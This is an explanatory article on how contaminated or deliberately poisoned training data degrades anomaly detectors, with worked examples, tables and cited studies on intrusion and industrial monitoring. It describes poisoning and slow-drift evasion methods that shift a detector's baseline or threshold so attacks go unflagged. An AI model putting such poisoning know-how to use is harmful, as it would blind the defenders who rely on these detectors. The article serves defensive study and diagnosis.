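# False alarms and missed detections in anomaly detectors trained on poisoned data

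## What are false alarms and missed detections, and what does the threshold decide?

Anomaly detection uses past data to pick out new events that do not fit it. Banks use it against card fraud, and security teams use it to find intruders on computer networks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality, which the detector has to learn from data. The older alternative is a list of signatures, patterns that match known attacks. Signatures cannot match an attack that nobody has catalogued yet, but an anomaly detector can catch one because it needs only a model of normal activity.

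An anomaly detector makes two kinds of error. It raises false alarms over harmless events, and it misses some real attacks, which are called missed detections. How often it makes each error depends on the data it was trained on and on a number called the threshold.

### From traffic records to an alarm

Scarfone and Mell (2007), in the US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, describe a network on which web traffic takes up an average of 13% of the bandwidth at the Internet border during working hours. A simple detector for that link starts with a training period, usually days and sometimes weeks long, in which it records the web share hour by hour. Suppose the hourly figures average 13% with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 percentage points. The detector uses only those two numbers to define normal traffic.

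Each new hour then gets an anomaly score, here the number of standard deviations by which the web share exceeds its average. An hour at 14% scores 0.5 and an hour at 21% scores 4. The threshold decides which scores raise an alarm. With a threshold of 3, only hours above 19% do.

Both errors are easy to produce on this link. Scarfone and Mell mention a maintenance job that moves large files once a month, which a short training period can easily miss. If the job pushes the link to 20%, the detector raises a false alarm. An intruder who slowly copies out a customer database, adding four percentage points to the usual 13%, gets a score of 2 and goes undetected.

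Working detectors follow the same scheme, but they monitor many quantities at once and use richer models than an average and a spread. Ruff and colleagues describe a common method, which estimates the probability density of events in normal operation and uses its negative logarithm as the score, so that rare events score high. The order of the scores matters more than their exact values. According to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), the usual aim is to rank events by how normal they are, and the threshold then divides the ranking in two.

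### Two error rates and the trade between them

The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of normal events that raise an alarm. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks (or of true anomalies generally) that raise no alarm. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019), a review of ways to reduce false alarms, names the detection rate and the false alarm rate as the main measures used in the field.

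A false alarm rate of 1% means that one normal event in a hundred sets off an alarm. The rate is a share of normal events, not of alarms, so most alarms can still be false where attacks are rare. Zohrevand and Glässer add that attacks tend to be unusual but many unusual events are innocent, so a detector can be very good at finding unusual events and still raise many false alarms.

An idealised case makes the arithmetic visible. Let the scores of normal events follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the scores of anomalies follow one with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The operator sets the threshold at the mean of the training scores plus three standard deviations. If the training data are clean, that comes to 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then:

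- false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(3) = 0.135%
- miss rate = Φ(3 − 5) = Φ(−2) = 2.3%

About 135 normal events in 100,000 score above 3 by chance, and about 23 anomalies in 1,000 score below it. This pair of rates is the detector's operating point. Moving the threshold while leaving both bell curves alone gives other operating points:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.135% |
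| 2.5 | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 50% |

No row has both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than another. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 removes nearly all the remaining false alarms but multiplies the misses by seven. Both rates could fall together only if the scores changed so that the two curves overlapped less. The best row for an operator depends on the application. Ruff and colleagues suggest leaning towards more alarms where a missed anomaly has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or fraud, and towards fewer in monitoring tasks that generate a great deal of data. According to Scarfone and Mell, many organisations accept extra false alarms in order to miss less, although this takes more of their analysts' time.

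On real data, the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections can be much worse than in the table, or almost absent. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) reports tests of a detector that models normal data as a mixture of bell curves and sets its threshold from normal training scores to hit a chosen false alarm rate. On the Mammography benchmark, lowering the target rate from 1% to 0.1% cut the detection rate from 34% to 20%. On KDD-http, a set of web connection records, the detector caught every anomaly at both settings. The results differ because the scores of normal and anomalous events overlap more in some datasets than in others.

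The 0.135% figure holds only because the example's normal scores follow a bell curve exactly, and Zohrevand and Glässer note that real data often lie far from any textbook distribution. In the same tests, even thresholds fitted with some care to the extreme scores sometimes missed their targets. On Mammography, a threshold set for 0.1% false alarms produced 0.16%, and on the benchmarks with the most variables the rate drifted above target. A false alarm rate that differs somewhat from its design value is therefore not, by itself, a reason to suspect an attack.

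### The ROC curve and the AUC

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Both rates are 100% when the threshold is so low that every event raises an alarm, and zero when it is so high that none does. If a detector scores events at random, its curve is a straight diagonal line between those two points. A useful detector's curve bows above the diagonal, towards the corner where the detection rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero. In the worked example, the curve is given by: detection rate = Φ(5 + Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and 5 is the distance between the two means.

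The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every anomaly scores above every normal event. In the example, the anomaly's score minus the normal event's score has mean 5 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(5/√2), about 0.9998.

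Researchers like the AUC because they can compute it without choosing a threshold, but this is also its weakness for evaluating a detector in service. In the example, the AUC is 0.9998 whether the threshold is 3 or 5, even though half of all attacks get through at 5. Corrupted training data can do harm by moving the threshold without changing the order of the scores, or by disrupting that order. Only the second kind of harm lowers the AUC, so a poisoning experiment that measures only AUC will miss any damage that comes through the threshold alone.

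### Why the training data come from live operation

All of this assumed clean training data. Experts could check every record, but hardly anyone can afford that. Ruff and colleagues say that data in which every example is confidently labelled normal is rare in practice. Labelled attacks are scarcer still, and the few available do not cover all the ways an event can be abnormal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists as one advantage of anomaly detectors that an industrial plant can record its normal operation more easily than it can assemble a comprehensive set of attacks. So engineers take whatever unlabelled data the system produced over some period and assume that nearly all of it was normal.

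Anomaly detectors also need repeated retraining, because staff change their habits and factories change their processes. Scarfone and Mell warn that a fixed profile of normal behaviour eventually becomes inaccurate. Training periods can be short. In Sentinel, a current security product from Microsoft, one model learns from the previous 14 days of logs how much each user downloads through a company's remote-access system, then flags unusually high volumes in the past day. Other Sentinel models train on 7 or 21 days.

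Retraining is standard advice for infrastructure too. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in several countries, urges operators of infrastructure such as power plants and waterworks to keep updating their models with new operational data to reduce false positives and false negatives. It also urges them to protect their data against "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". Both pieces of advice are sound, but they conflict, because every update that lets a detector follow legitimate change also gives bad records a chance to enter. Designers have known this for a long time. Undated slides from the research institute SRI describe NIDES, an early intrusion detector that updated its profiles of users every day and gave older data less and less weight. The slides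 list defeat by "slowly moving to a new norm" as one weakness of the statistical approach.

### How corrupted records get in

Contamination is the presence of anomalies or corrupted records in data that the operator assumes is normal. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of contaminated data as a mixture, P = (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal events, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the share of the training data drawn from P⁻. With 10,000 training records and η at 1%, 100 records are bad, and the operator doesn't know which. As η grows, the learned boundary around normal behaviour shifts to include the bad points, and the detector becomes worse at separating normal events from anomalies.

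Much of this poisoning is accidental. A machine may already be wearing out, unnoticed, when engineers record its "normal" vibration. Industrial training sets combine sources such as exports from historians (the databases that archive a plant's measurements), alarm logs and operators' notes, which automated programs then process. A mistake at any of these points can put an attack into the normal data, for example if a single operator logs an intrusion as maintenance.

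An intruder may also be inside the network before training starts. Scarfone and Mell call the inclusion of malicious activity in a profile a common problem with anomaly-based products. Some products let administrators remove activity they know is malicious, but this does not help with an intrusion they have not found. If the slow theft of the database on the example link was already running during the training period, the average and the spread include hours at 17%, and the detector has learned to treat the theft as normal.

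Poisoning is deliberate corruption of the data from which a detector or its threshold is learned. The mixture formula still applies, but η predicts the harm less well because a poisoner chooses where the bad records go. Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known methods implicitly treat anomalies as if they were spread evenly over all possible values. Accidental faults may be spread roughly that way, but an attacker can put every false record where it most shifts the average, the spread or the boundary. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues attribute the problem to an assumption behind many learning methods, that training data and later data come from the same distribution. Real data sources often violate this assumption, and an attacker who controls some of the training records can violate it on purpose.

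### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which the attacker disguises the event being checked without altering the detector. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) separates the two by stage, with poisoning occurring during training and evasion modifying the samples given to a trained model. Barreno and colleagues drew much the same distinction in 2010 between "causative" attacks, which influence training, and "exploratory" attacks, which do not.

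The intruder who keeps each hour of copying down to 17% is evading the detector. Evasion can raise the miss rate for the attacks that use it, but the average is still 13% and the threshold still corresponds to 19%, so a less careful intruder would still set off the alarm. In the worked example, evasion reshapes one attack so that it scores 2.5 instead of 5, while the threshold stays at 3 and the false alarm rate at 0.135%. If the intruder had instead poisoned the training data by sending harmless web traffic through the link for some weeks before the theft, the next retraining would have learned a higher average, and every later event would be scored against the altered profile. Poisoning can therefore change the false alarm rate, as well as the miss rate for attacks in which the poisoner had no part.

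Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate when a detector updates itself continuously. Scarfone and Mell describe an attacker who begins with small amounts of malicious activity and increases them so slowly that the detector's profile of normal activity absorbs each increase. They classify this as evasion, and each increase does get past the current detector. But it also enters the data for the next update, so under NIST's later division the attacker is poisoning the detector too.

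## How can poisoned data make both errors worse at once?

When an anomaly detector's scores are fixed, moving its threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Poisoned training data can change the scores, so the detector can end up with both more false alarms and more missed detections.

Poisoned data can increase both false alarms and missed detections through loss of separation, in which the poison changes the scores so that normal events and anomalies overlap more. This lowers the ROC curve. In threshold displacement, the poison moves the threshold but leaves events in the same order, from most normal to most anomalous, so one error grows while the other shrinks.

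### Threshold displacement

Take the idealised detector again, with normal scores centred on 0, anomalies on 5, and the threshold three standard deviations above the mean of the training scores. Suppose now that 5% of the training data comes from the anomaly distribution. Then:

- mean = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.25
- variance = 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 5² = 2.19, so the standard deviation is 1.48
- threshold = 0.25 + 3 × 1.48 = 4.69

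The 1 in the variance is the spread within each group, and the other term comes from the distance between the two groups. The threshold rises from 3 to 4.69, with 0.25 of the increase coming from the mean and the rest from the larger standard deviation. The miss rate rises from 2.3% to Φ(4.69 − 5), or about 38%. False alarms fall from 1,350 per million normal events to about 1.4.

Smaller and larger doses of the same contamination give the following results:

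| Share of anomalies in the training data | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 0.135% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.40 | 0.034% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 3.76 | 0.008% | 11% |
| 5% | 4.69 | 0.00014% | 38% |
| 10% | 5.91 | practically 0 | 82% |

The scores are the same in every row, so the AUC stays at 0.9998. An operator can restore the original false alarm rate of 0.135% and miss rate of 2.3% by resetting the threshold to 3, without retraining.

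Anomalies in the training data widen the spread that this rule measures them against, which makes them harder to flag even if the data aren't normally distributed. Chamness and Traylor (2016) show in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* that if k of n values are equally extreme outliers, none of them can lie more than √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)) standard deviations from the mean. In a large sample with a share η of outliers, the limit is close to √((1 − η)/η), which is 4.4 when η is 5% and 3 when it is 10%. A rule of three standard deviations can therefore never flag a block of identical outliers that makes up a tenth of the data, however far away they lie.

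Chamness and Traylor found the limit in records from more than 600,000 disk drives in backup servers. The drives worked in groups of 14, and the researchers compared each drive's workload with its group's average. No drive scored above 3.474. That is the highest score the formula allows for one outlier among 14, though the team that supplied the data attributed it to physical constraints. With two equally overloaded drives in a group, the limit drops to 2.36, so a cutoff of 3 would miss both. This matters because these groups can survive two drive failures but lose data if a third drive fails.

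*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a smaller example, with five measurements of a length between 6.25 and 6.34. Recording 6.31 as 63.1 by mistake raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so the usual cutoff of 2.5 misses it. It still ranks as the most anomalous value, because the other four are all 0.45 standard deviations from the mean, and any cutoff between 0.45 and 1.79 would flag it alone.

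Displacement can also lower the threshold. If half of the training records were copies of one exactly average event, the standard deviation in the worked example would fall to 0.71 and the threshold to 2.12. False alarms would rise to 1.7% and misses would fall to 0.2%. A stuck sensor that repeats its last reading could have this effect without an attacker.

### Loss of separation

Poisoned data has to change the anomaly scores to make both errors worse. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector in which this effect is easy to see. It averages all its training points to find a centre and raises an alarm when a new event lies further from the centre than a fixed radius.

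Suppose normal events in one dimension have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector's radius is 3. With clean training data, the centre is at 0 and the detector accepts everything between −3 and 3. If 5% of the training data lies at 40, the centre moves to 0.05 × 40 = 2. The radius is still 3, so the detector now accepts everything between −1 and 5.

| | Clean, centre at 0 | Poisoned, centre at 2 |
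|---|---|---|
| Range without an alarm | −3 to 3 | −1 to 5 |
| False alarm rate | 0.27% | 16% |
| Miss rate, attacks centred on 4.5 | 6.7% | 69% |
| Miss rate, attacks centred on −4.5 | 6.7% | 0.02% |
| AUC, attacks centred on 4.5 | 0.9985 | 0.64 |

The accepted range has shifted towards the attacks, which are centred on 4.5, and now runs from −1 to 5. The detector therefore raises false alarms on the normal events below −1, about 16% of them, and misses the attacks below 5, about 69% of them.

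Changing the radius can't fix both errors. Widening it to 4.78 brings false alarms back to 0.27%, but the detector then misses 99% of the attacks. Narrowing it to 1 brings misses back to 6.7%, but 84% of normal events then trigger an alarm. The problem is in the distances, since a typical attack now lies only slightly further from the centre than a typical normal event.

The damage also depends on which side the attacks fall. The detector catches attacks on the far side, around −4.5, better than before the poisoning. Anyone who tested it with only those attacks would find more false alarms and fewer misses, and might conclude that the threshold was set too low.

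Simple screening would remove training points at 40, but in Kloft and Laskov's setting the detector keeps learning during operation, and the attacker moves the centre in many small steps by adding points that the detector accepts as normal. The centre's final position determines the errors, however it got there. The result also depends on the fixed radius. If the operator had recomputed the radius as three standard deviations of the same poisoned data, it would have grown to about 26, and the detector would have missed almost every attack and raised almost no false alarms.

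### The same poison in two detectors

The kind of damage bad records cause depends on both the records and the detector. In the first example, the 5% of anomalies around 5 only shifted the threshold, but the same anomalies can ruin the ranking of a more flexible model.

When a detector that scores events by their probability density is trained on contaminated data, it learns the density of the whole mixture rather than that of normal events, as *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* explains. If the contamination is spread evenly over all possible values, it adds the same small amount to the density everywhere. The scores therefore keep their order, and a new threshold repairs the detector.

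Contamination concentrated around 5 adds a second hump there, and a model that fits its training data more closely also reproduces that hump more closely. The learned density at 5 is then about the same as at 2.4, so the detector rates an attack at 5 as no more anomalous than a mildly unusual normal event. Suppose the model reproduces its training distribution exactly and the operator holds false alarms at 0.135%. The detector would miss 3.6% of attacks if trained on clean data, but 96% if trained on the contaminated data. Bringing misses back to 3.6% would require a false alarm rate of about 1.5%, eleven times higher than before.

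### What a smaller gap costs

The centre and the second hump are particular cases, but any loss of separation has the same general effect. In the idealised detector, the means of the two bell curves are 5 apart. If the poison shrinks that gap, the operator can keep the old false alarm rate, keep the old miss rate, or put the threshold halfway between the two means.

| Gap between the means | Miss rate if false alarms stay at 0.135% | False alarm rate if misses stay at 2.3% | Each error with the threshold halfway | AUC |
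|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.135% | 0.62% | 0.9998 |
| 4 | 16% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| 3 | 50% | 16% | 6.7% | 0.983 |
| 2 | 84% | 50% | 16% | 0.921 |

With a gap of 2, a threshold of 3 still keeps false alarms at 0.135%, but it is now one standard deviation above the average anomaly score, so the detector misses 84% of anomalies. Keeping misses at 2.3% requires lowering the threshold to 0, the average score of a normal event, so half of all normal events raise alarms. A compromise threshold of 1 misses 16% of anomalies and raises alarms on 16% of normal events.

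The AUC in the last column understates the damage. It falls only from 0.9998 to 0.921, and 0.92 would count as good in many applications, but an operator who used to get one false alarm in 740 normal events now has to choose between missing most attacks and flagging half of all events. The AUC stays high because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including those too high for any operator to accept, where even a damaged detector catches nearly all attacks.

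### Masking and swamping

Rousseeuw and Hubert use the term masking when outliers pull a fitted model so strongly towards themselves that it no longer reveals them, and swamping when good data points start to look like outliers. Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, apply both terms only to errors that the outliers themselves caused. The 2.3% of anomalies that score below 3 in the clean example are therefore ordinary misses, while the further 36% that the contaminated training data hides are masked.

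Raising the threshold produces masking without swamping. Schultze and Pawlitschko prove a sharp version of this for nonnegative data such as lifetimes. One classical test divides the largest value in the sample by the sample mean, and outliers can only make that mean larger. A test's breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that can make it fail completely. For masking, this test's breakdown point falls towards zero as the sample grows, so a tiny share of outliers can hide an arbitrarily large outlier. For swamping, it is at least one half. Replacing the mean with a suitably scaled median raises the breakdown point for masking to one half as well.

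Loss of separation can produce both effects, and Rousseeuw and Hubert show that a few points are enough to cause it. They plot 47 stars from one cluster by surface temperature and brightness. Most belong to the main sequence, along which hotter stars are brighter, but four are giants that do not follow this pattern. These four giants make an ordinary least-squares line through all 47 stars slope the wrong way. The giants then lie no further from the line than some main-sequence stars do, so no cutoff on that distance can pick out the giants alone. In the earlier example, by contrast, the misrecorded length still ranked first.

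Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026) show masking and swamping together in a simulation in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*. They generated 200 cases in which ten quantities predict ten others, and corrupted 20 of the cases. They then fitted an ordinary regression and measured how far each case lay from its predicted value. They judged those distances using the true size of the random errors and a cutoff that about 1% of clean cases should exceed, so the contamination could not affect the cutoff. Several corrupted cases fell below the cutoff (masking), and many clean cases rose above it (swamping). A regression designed to resist outliers, fitted to the same data, put every corrupted case above the cutoff and almost every clean case below it.

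That result is enough to identify the mechanism. If a clean case scores above the cutoff and a corrupted one scores below it, the detector has ranked them in the wrong order, and moving the cutoff cannot change that order.

*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) reports simulations of a procedure that leaves out one data point at a time and checks how much the fit changes. In data built to produce strong masking, the procedure found far fewer of the harmful points than a method designed for groups of them, and its false positive rate exceeded the intended 5%. The false positive rate came close to 100% in data built to produce swamping.

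Zohrevand and Glässer apply the terms masking and swamping to intrusion detection. In their example of masking, gradual poisoning of a self-updating detector moves its threshold until the detector misses a real attack. Swamping happens when a group of outlying records pulls the mean towards itself, leaving normal events far from the new mean, as in the detector with its centre at 2.

### Separation lost on real data

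The worked examples prove that loss of separation is possible, but not that it is common. Bershtman and Cohen (2026) provide better evidence in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*. They ran 18 methods on 47 benchmark datasets, using both anomaly-free training data and training data that contained anomalies at each dataset's natural rate. They measured performance by AUC, so the losses they found cannot come from displacement.

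The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded an event's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Its average AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.654. The AUC of a plain nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an event by its distance to the closest training records, fell from 0.851 to 0.739. Isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits of the data isolate an event, lost much less, falling from 0.796 to 0.764. Bershtman and Cohen explain that the large losses occur because an anomaly in the training data makes later anomalies like it look normal.

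These figures come from natural contamination, not from an attacker who chose the records. The two settings also divided the data differently, which may account for a small part of each gap. Two of the weakest methods on clean data did better when trained on contaminated data, with SOD rising from 0.587 to 0.691 and COF from 0.557 to 0.664. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that deliberate poisoning badly degraded the ROC curve of a traffic detector on the Abilene backbone network.

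With the nearest-neighbour detector, poisoning can make attacks harder to separate from normal events without raising both errors at the current threshold. Adding training records can reduce an event's distance to its closest record but cannot increase it, so the event's score can fall but not rise. At a fixed threshold, the added records can therefore cause more misses but not more false alarms. False alarms increase when the operator lowers the threshold to catch the missed attacks, because some normal events have similar scores.

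*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* separates the two mechanisms. The experiment added recorded attacks to the training data of detectors for a water-treatment testbed but kept the threshold-setting data clean and labelled. Each contaminated detector then got a new threshold, chosen for a high F1 score. F1 combines the detection rate with precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and is high only when both are high. If the contamination had only shifted the thresholds, the new ones would have restored F1 to its previous level.

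Adding attack records equal to 1% of the clean training data more than halved the F1 scores of several detectors. F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.40 for LOF, from 0.848 to about 0.34 for a nearest-neighbour detector, and from 0.874 to about 0.31 for ABOD, which uses the angles between data points. Attacks made up 12% of the test data, so a detector that raised an alarm at every reading would have scored 0.22.

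### Telling the two apart

An operator can apply the same logic to a detector in service, given a set of events known to be normal or anomalous and a record of the two error rates from before the suspected poisoning. The operator scores the events with the suspect detector and tries every threshold. If some threshold restores both earlier error rates, the poison shifted the threshold, and resetting it is enough. If none does, the model itself is damaged and needs retraining on cleaner data.

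The rule works because displacement moves the operating point along an unchanged ROC curve, whereas loss of separation lowers the curve. If the false alarm rate and the miss rate both rise on the same test events, that is enough to prove that separation has been lost, because the detection rate never falls along a single ROC curve as the false alarm rate rises. Separation can also be lost without both rates rising, as with the density detector with the second hump, where only the miss rate rose at a constant false alarm rate.

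In many cases, a new threshold will recover only part of the old performance, and the gap that remains at the best threshold is due to damage to the model. This test covers only the kinds of attack in the test set. If that set contained only attacks around −4.5, the detector whose centre moved to 2 would appear undamaged, because a radius of about 5 restores both old error rates. At that radius, the detector would miss almost all attacks around 4.5.

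## What does each error cost an operator, and which does an attacker want?

False alarms take up an operator's staff time, and missed attacks can lead to theft or damage. How much the operator loses to each depends on the two error rates and on the numbers of normal events and attacks. Normal events usually outnumber attacks by thousands to one.

### Why most alarms are false

The classic account of how rare attacks make most alarms false is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is the share of all events that are really attacks, and people commit the fallacy when they judge an alarm without considering it. Axelsson imagines a small computer site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. Bayes' theorem gives the precision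 of the alarms, which is the chance that an alarm is real:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% are real at 1 in 1,000. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has 58% real alarms. Axelsson could find published results for only two anomaly detectors, and both had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for this imaginary site.

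The same arithmetic applies to the idealised detector from the earlier sections. Suppose it checks a million events a day, 100 of them attacks. The table compares the clean detector with two altered versions. In one, the threshold has moved to 4.69 because anomalies made up 5% of the training data. In the other, the gap between normal and anomalous scores has shrunk from 5 to 2.

| Detector | False alarms a day | Attacks detected | Attacks missed | Precision |
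|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, threshold 3 | 1,350 | 98 | 2 | 7% |
| Threshold displaced to 4.69 | 1 or 2 | 62 | 38 | 98% |
| Gap reduced to 2, threshold 3 | 1,350 | 16 | 84 | 1.2% |
| Gap reduced to 2, threshold 1 | 159,000 | 84 | 16 | 0.05% |

With the displaced threshold, analysts open about 63 alarms a day instead of 1,448, and nearly all of the 63 are real attacks. But 38 attacks a day get through, up from two. Precision can improve while protection gets worse because precision is calculated only from events that raised an alarm, which leaves out missed attacks.

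Checking the events that raised no alarm doesn't help much either. Axelsson points out that when attacks are rare, such an event is almost certainly harmless, however bad the detector is. With the displaced threshold, 99.996% of these events are harmless, so an analyst who picked them at random would check about 26,000, on average, to find one missed attack.

### Expected cost and the best threshold

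To compare the rows of the table, an operator has to put a price on each error:

expected daily cost = (normal events × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) + (attacks × miss rate × cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the clean detector costs the equivalent of about 3,600 false alarms a day. The one with the displaced threshold costs about 38,000, even though it has almost eliminated false alarms. With the gap reduced to 2, the cost is about 85,000 at a threshold of 3 and 175,000 at a threshold of 1. Having no detector would cost 100,000, since all 100 attacks would succeed, so the detector with the reduced gap is worse than none at a threshold of 1.

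At the best threshold, a slight increase would save exactly as much in false alarms as it would add in missed attacks. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means d apart, this happens at:

best threshold = d/2 + ln(R)/d

R is the number of normal events times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the number of attacks times the cost of a missed attack. In the example, R is about 10. R is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point, so when poisoning lowers the curve, that point moves.

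| Gap between the means | Best threshold | False alarms a day | Attacks missed | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.96 | 1,500 | 2 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 2.58 | 5,000 | 8 | 12,700 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 11,700 | 23 | 34,900 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 15,700 | 56 | 71,700 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2,500 | 96 | 99,000 |

As the gap shrinks from 5 to 2, the best threshold falls and both errors become more common. Below a gap of about 2.1, the best threshold rises again because the scores carry so little information that most alarms are not worth raising. With a gap of 1, the detector saves only 1% compared with having no detector. As the gap approaches zero, the best threshold rises without limit, which is equivalent to switching the detector off.

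The figure of 1,000 is made up, and few operators know the real one. A wrong guess does more harm once the detector is damaged. If the operator gets R wrong by a factor of ten, the chosen threshold is off by 0.46 when the gap is 5, and by 1.15 when the damage has reduced the gap to 2.

The formula also assumes that staff investigate every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

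### How many alarms can staff investigate?

A security operations centre is the team that reviews an organisation's alarms. SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed centre is 2 to 10 people.

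At that pace, the clean detector's 1,448 daily alarms would occupy 30 analysts. A team of ten could open only 480, so it would have to raise the threshold to about 3.36, where the detector still catches 95 of the 100 attacks. If the gap shrinks to 2, the 480 highest-scoring events include only about ten attacks. A smaller gap therefore mainly causes a team with fixed hours to miss more attacks, because it has no time to open extra false alarms.

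In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recommend that analysts rank alerts by risk and work down the list until their time runs out, instead of relying on a fixed threshold. As an example of the load, they report that one of several security tools in a company's network raised 15,060 alerts in a week.

The most detailed field measurement is in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 115 million network alerts that a nine-person centre at a US supercomputing facility received between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

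Many of the other alerts were not mistakes in the usual sense, since at least 27% came from failed attacks and 49% correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation. The centre's network alerts also could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The alerts came from hand-written rules at a single, unusually open research network, so the figures are a better guide to the scale of the problem than to how an anomaly detector would perform elsewhere.

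Surveys suggest that many alerts go unread, but disagree about how many:

- *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI. Teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false.
- The SANS Institute's 2025 survey found that two-thirds of teams could not keep up and that nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated.
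- Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) reports that 67% of teams received more than 2,000 alerts a day. Teams spent 14.1 hours a week on false ones. The security company Illumio commissioned the survey.
- Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* covers a report from Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts.

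Most of these numbers are respondents' own estimates, and several come from companies that sell a remedy. But even at the lowest figure, if staff skip a third of the clean detector's alarms at random, they see only 65 of the 98 attacks it detects. If they skip half, they see 49, fewer than with the displaced threshold.

Staff don't have to choose alerts at random. Uetz and colleagues tested a ranking based on signs such as how rare an alert is and how many different alerts the same machine has raised. Across eight sets of alerts, the ranking separated true alerts from false ones with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the severity levels the tools assigned.

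The usual measures of a centre's work would not reveal a displaced threshold. "Number of incidents handled" has been the most commonly reported measure for ten years running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) had 444 respondents, of whom roughly 150 completed the metrics section. A fall from 98 incidents a day to 62 could mean that the detector missed more attacks or that fewer occurred.

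A shorter alarm queue is just as ambiguous. Uetz and colleagues mention one centre that reported an 80% cut in alerts as a success, and warn that such changes may increase missed attacks if they aren't systematically evaluated. The displaced threshold cuts alarms by 96%, so it could also be mistaken for a success.

### Integrity and availability attacks

In an integrity attack, the attacker wants to get hostile events past the detector and so needs misses. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the detector, or the service it protects, unusable. Barreno and colleagues (2010) give an example of each. A virus author wants the virus to pass as harmless, while a dishonest merchant wants false alarms that block a competitor's customers as intruders. They generally assume that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses, so the attacker's goal determines which term of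 the cost formula grows.

Researchers have not defined availability attacks consistently. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes them as causing so many false alarms and missed detections that the system becomes effectively unusable. The 2010 paper ties them to denial of service, "usually via false positives". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) defines them by both errors again, though its explanation describes false positives, in which the filter wrongly blocks harmless events.

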